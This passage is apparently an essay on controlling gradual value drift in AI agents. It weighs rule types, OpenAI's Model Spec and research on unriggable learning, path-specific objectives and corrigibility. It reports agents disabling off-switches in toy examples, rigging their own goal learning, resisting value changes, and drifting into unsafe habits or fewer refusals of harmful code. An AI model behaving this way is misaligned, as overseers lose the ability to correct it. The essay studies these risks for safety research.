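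| Effect | Doing anything that increases generosity | The pill, the box and the relief clerk's job | Almost any experience that affects his values | What each act does to him |
| Intention | Doing anything in order to become more generous | The pill and the box, but not the clerk's job | Deliberate practice, even if it changes him very little | Why he acts |
| Cumulative distance | Becoming more than 5% less attached to money than at the start | Any of them, once the total is large enough | Large changes, even for good reasons | His attachment now and at the start |

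Developers can easily enforce a rule against explicit edits by locking the file that contains an agent's instructions and recording every attempt to change it. But the agent can still change through its memories, and the lock also prevents harmless edits, such as a note that the user prefers kilometres.

A rule against effects covers much more, but nobody could follow it literally. The relief clerk couldn't have taken his job, and people would have to avoid novels and new friends because either might change them. If the uncle exempts small effects, his rule again limits only single steps. The overseer would also have to know in advance how each act would affect the agent, and Acland and Levy's gym-goers mostly couldn't predict this even about themselves.

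A rule against intending to change one's own values leaves people free to learn in ways they didn't plan. It targets agents that steer themselves towards new values, which may be the most dangerous kind. But it doesn't cover the relief clerk or the personal assistants in *SEABench*, which picked up unsafe ways of working while trying to finish ordinary tasks. Intentions are also hard to check, since the nephew could tell the executor that he gives to the shelter for the tax relief.

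Only the rule about cumulative distance directly limits the total change. The overseer doesn't need to know how or why the agent changed, and can use a fairly crude test. An executor who can detect only changes of 5% or more will never notice changes of 0.9% if he compares the man each day with the day before. If he instead compares the man with how he was in January, he will notice after the sixth change.

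This comparison is much easier with software than with people because developers can keep an exact copy of the original agent, as Das and colleagues did in *SEABench*.

A distance rule covers only what is measured, though. If the executor looks only at money, the man could become very generous with his time. An agent could likewise drift in ways that no test measures. The starting point must also stay fixed. If the executor resets it every January, the man can lose 5% of his remaining attachment each year and have less than half of the original left after fourteen years.

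A limit on cumulative distance is probably the best basis for a rule about gradual change. It works better alongside a rule against unauthorised edits, because a single edit can do great damage before the next test.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists self-modification, along with hacking and deception, among high-risk activities that are "always prohibited unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". The rule restricts a mechanism by which a model could change itself.

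OpenAI doesn't define self-modification in that passage. If the term means only direct rewrites, an agent that slowly changes through its memories doesn't break the rule. If it includes gradual change, the rule covers nearly everything an agent learns, which OpenAI presumably didn't intend. The exception would also allow a hundred small edits that someone authorised one by one, even if that person never considered their total effect. The assistants in *SEABench*, for example, had permission to rewrite their own instructions.

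The "No other objectives" section of OpenAI's *Model Spec* limits models to goals that follow from their instructions and from the version of the Spec they trained on. They must not "adopt, optimize for, or directly pursue any additional goals", such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power. This rule mostly covers what an agent does intentionally. The word "adopt" may also cover goals an agent acquires without meaning to, but an agent is unlikely to follow the rule if it doesn't notice the new goal.

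Tying a model to one version gives it the fixed reference point that a distance rule needs, but OpenAI doesn't say how far the model may move from that point or ask it to check. OpenAI also has a rule about effects, which is that models should keep side effects to a minimum, especially irreversible ones. Its examples include spending money, sending emails and deleting files, but not changes to the model's own later values.

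These rules are instructions to the model, but OpenAI can also test its models from outside. The company is committed to the principle that humanity should control how AI behaviour develops, which is broad enough to cover gradual change. It also admits that the models in its products don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record further updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes concern teenage users, false premises in questions, and honesty about what a model can do. The notes mention no change to the rules on self-modification or additional goals, though both updates included minor edits that OpenAI doesn't describe.

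### Learning a goal without being able to choose it

Designers could try to make sure that an agent can't influence its values, or has nothing to gain by doing so, instead of forbidding it to change them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. The goal is a reward function, which gives each possible history a score. Such an agent may have an incentive to steer its own learning towards a goal that is easy to achieve.

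Let $h$ be everything the agent has done and observed by the end, and let $\pi$ be its policy. Let $e(h)$ be the average of the reward functions that are still possible after $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The learning process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy. In other words, the agent can't change which goal it should expect to end up with.

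The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal depends only on what the world is like, and the agent's actions only help it find out. If $R$ is a reward function and $\mu$ is a way the world might be, this means that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier, so success as a banker scores 10 and success as a doctor scores 1. Suppose the parents agree, but the child doesn't know what they think. Asking either parent only reveals their shared opinion, so the process is uninfluenceable.

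Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career. Suppose instead that the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The process is then riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

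Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half whether or not it swaps. It will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

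Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child's problem on a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and a parent on either side. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without asking, it counted each career as equally likely to be right, so it went for the money and gave itself a score of 4.9. It scored −0.1 by the goal it should have had. An agent whose learning was uninfluenceable went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

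They show that designers can use a counterfactual to make any such process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to pursue whatever goal somebody writes in an envelope during the next hour can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if designers instead tell it to pursue the goal that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on.

The stingy man's learning is riggable if practice makes people like whatever they practise, because he can choose his values by choosing what to practise. If Burnyeat is right that practice reveals what was already good about giving, the man's learning is closer to uninfluenceable.

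The great attraction of this approach is that if one act can't move the goal, a thousand small ones can't either. But Armstrong and colleagues assume an agent that optimally pursues the goal it has learned, so they don't show that a real agent's working habits would stay the same. They also say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, with little chance to correct mistakes later.

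### Taking away the reason to change

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, want to remove an agent's incentive to influence "delicate" parts of the world. A part is delicate if designers can't easily specify what they want from it and deliberate influence could easily harm it. Their main example is people's preferences. A system that recommends videos may get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable.

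A path-specific objective scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. Suppose one video would earn five clicks now and twenty more later, because it makes the viewer angrier and angry people click more. A second video would earn six clicks now and leave the viewer's mood alone. A system that maximises total clicks chooses the first video, by 25 to 6. Under a path-specific objective, the twenty later clicks don't count, so the system chooses the second, by 6 to 5.

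Designers could treat an agent's own values as the delicate part, so that the agent gets no credit for anything it gains by coming to want something else. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that removing an agent's incentive to influence something does not make the agent try to leave it alone or keep it constant, so the agent may still change it as a side effect. This is in effect a rule about intention that designers enforce through training, so it does not cover the relief clerk either.

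For this reason, the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but withstands random fumbling. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable. The values of current AI agents probably are not, since the coding agent that summarised its own successful strategies became much less likely to refuse requests for harmful code.

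The method also requires designers to know how an action leads to its rewards. They can't generally work this out from experiments alone, except for effects over a single step.

### Keeping mistakes correctable

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to ensure that people can change an agent's goals after it starts work. A goal is corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to avoid shutdown or changes to the goal made through proper channels. Most goals aren't corrigible, because an agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it. Hudson cites evidence that some language models may already resist changes to their values.

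The method turns an ordinary goal into a corrigible one in three steps:

1. The designers replace the long-term goal with an immediate reward for each action, equal to how well the original goal is likely to turn out if the agent takes that action.
2. They let the agent reject any update at no cost, so it has no reason to pay for other ways of preventing one.
3. They score every action as though the agent had rejected updates, whether or not it did, and add a small bonus if it accepted them.

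Suppose an agent gains 10 points for fetching coffee and loses 1 for disabling its off-switch. If the switch works, there is an even chance that somebody will stop the agent before it gets the coffee. If the agent can't ignore the switch, it expects 5 points from leaving it alone and 9 from disabling it, so it disables it. After the transformation, with a bonus of 0.1, leaving the switch alone and accepting a shutdown scores 10.1, while disabling the switch scores at most 9.1, so the agent leaves it alone.

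Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross squares that might shut it down, some with proper authority and some without. It could disable either kind but was meant to disable only the improper ones. Agents with the transformed goal did this at a high rate. Ordinary agents almost never did, and neither did agents that got a bonus for being updated or agents programmed to accept every update.

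In the second experiment, an agent picked fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, its policy changed to one that picked only ripe fruit. The aim was for the agent to behave as if no such updates existed but accept any that came. The transformed agent came closest. Giving the agent a large bonus for being updated also worked fairly well, but it often ignored ripe fruit beside it and went looking for supervised fruit to get updated.

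The results are encouraging, but Hudson didn't test the method on language models. Hudson also proves that an agent with a transformed goal has no reason to tamper with that goal deliberately. This doesn't prevent accidental drift, but it would let people correct the drift if they noticed it before it did permanent harm or weakened the agent's willingness to accept corrections.

### Would strict rules prevent moral growth?

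The uncle wanted to stop his nephew from becoming a better man, and a stricter will might have succeeded. A fence protects bad values as well as good ones. A murderer offered pills that each made him 1% more reluctant to kill could use Alexander's method to stay 95% as murderous as before.

The same problem arises with AI. Developers may specify an agent's goal incorrectly, or the agent may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Hudson adds that developers' preferences may change, perhaps because AI has helped moral philosophers make progress. A rule that kept the agent near its starting point would then preserve values that its developers had rejected.

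One reply is that people can restrict who approves a change without forbidding change. A corrigible agent's goals can still be improved through proper channels, and Hudson suggests that such an agent could even help identify improvements, because it has no interest in keeping its present goal. The stingy man could likewise tell the executor what he learned about the shelter and ask for permission to give more.

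A distance rule can also trigger a review instead of a ban. When the man reaches the 5% limit, the executor could ask what changed his mind and raise the limit if the answer is good. The executor should still keep the record from the first January, so he can see how far a series of reasonable decisions has moved them both from where they started. Path-specific objectives are even less restrictive, because an agent can still grow in ways it had no incentive to seek.

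The objection is strongest against uninfluenceable learning, because its designers have to settle so much before the agent starts. It also applies, less strongly, to review, because reviewers can be wrong. An executor as stingy as the uncle, for example, would refuse every request. Hudson accepts that being able to update an agent doesn't guarantee that anyone knows of a good update, especially if the agent's work is beyond human understanding.

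Letting the agent decide for itself wouldn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to train its judgement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality very broadly. This is a good reason for caution, but a company that ties its models to a document it wrote is also making many moral judgements for them.

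For people, the objection seems decisive. Nobody has the right to keep the nephew stingy, and he can discuss his reasons with anyone he likes. Accepting some delay in moral growth is more reasonable for AI agents. If an overseer wrongly rejects an improvement, somebody can approve it later, provided people keep reviewing such decisions, but an agent that drifts until it no longer accepts correction may be hard to bring back.
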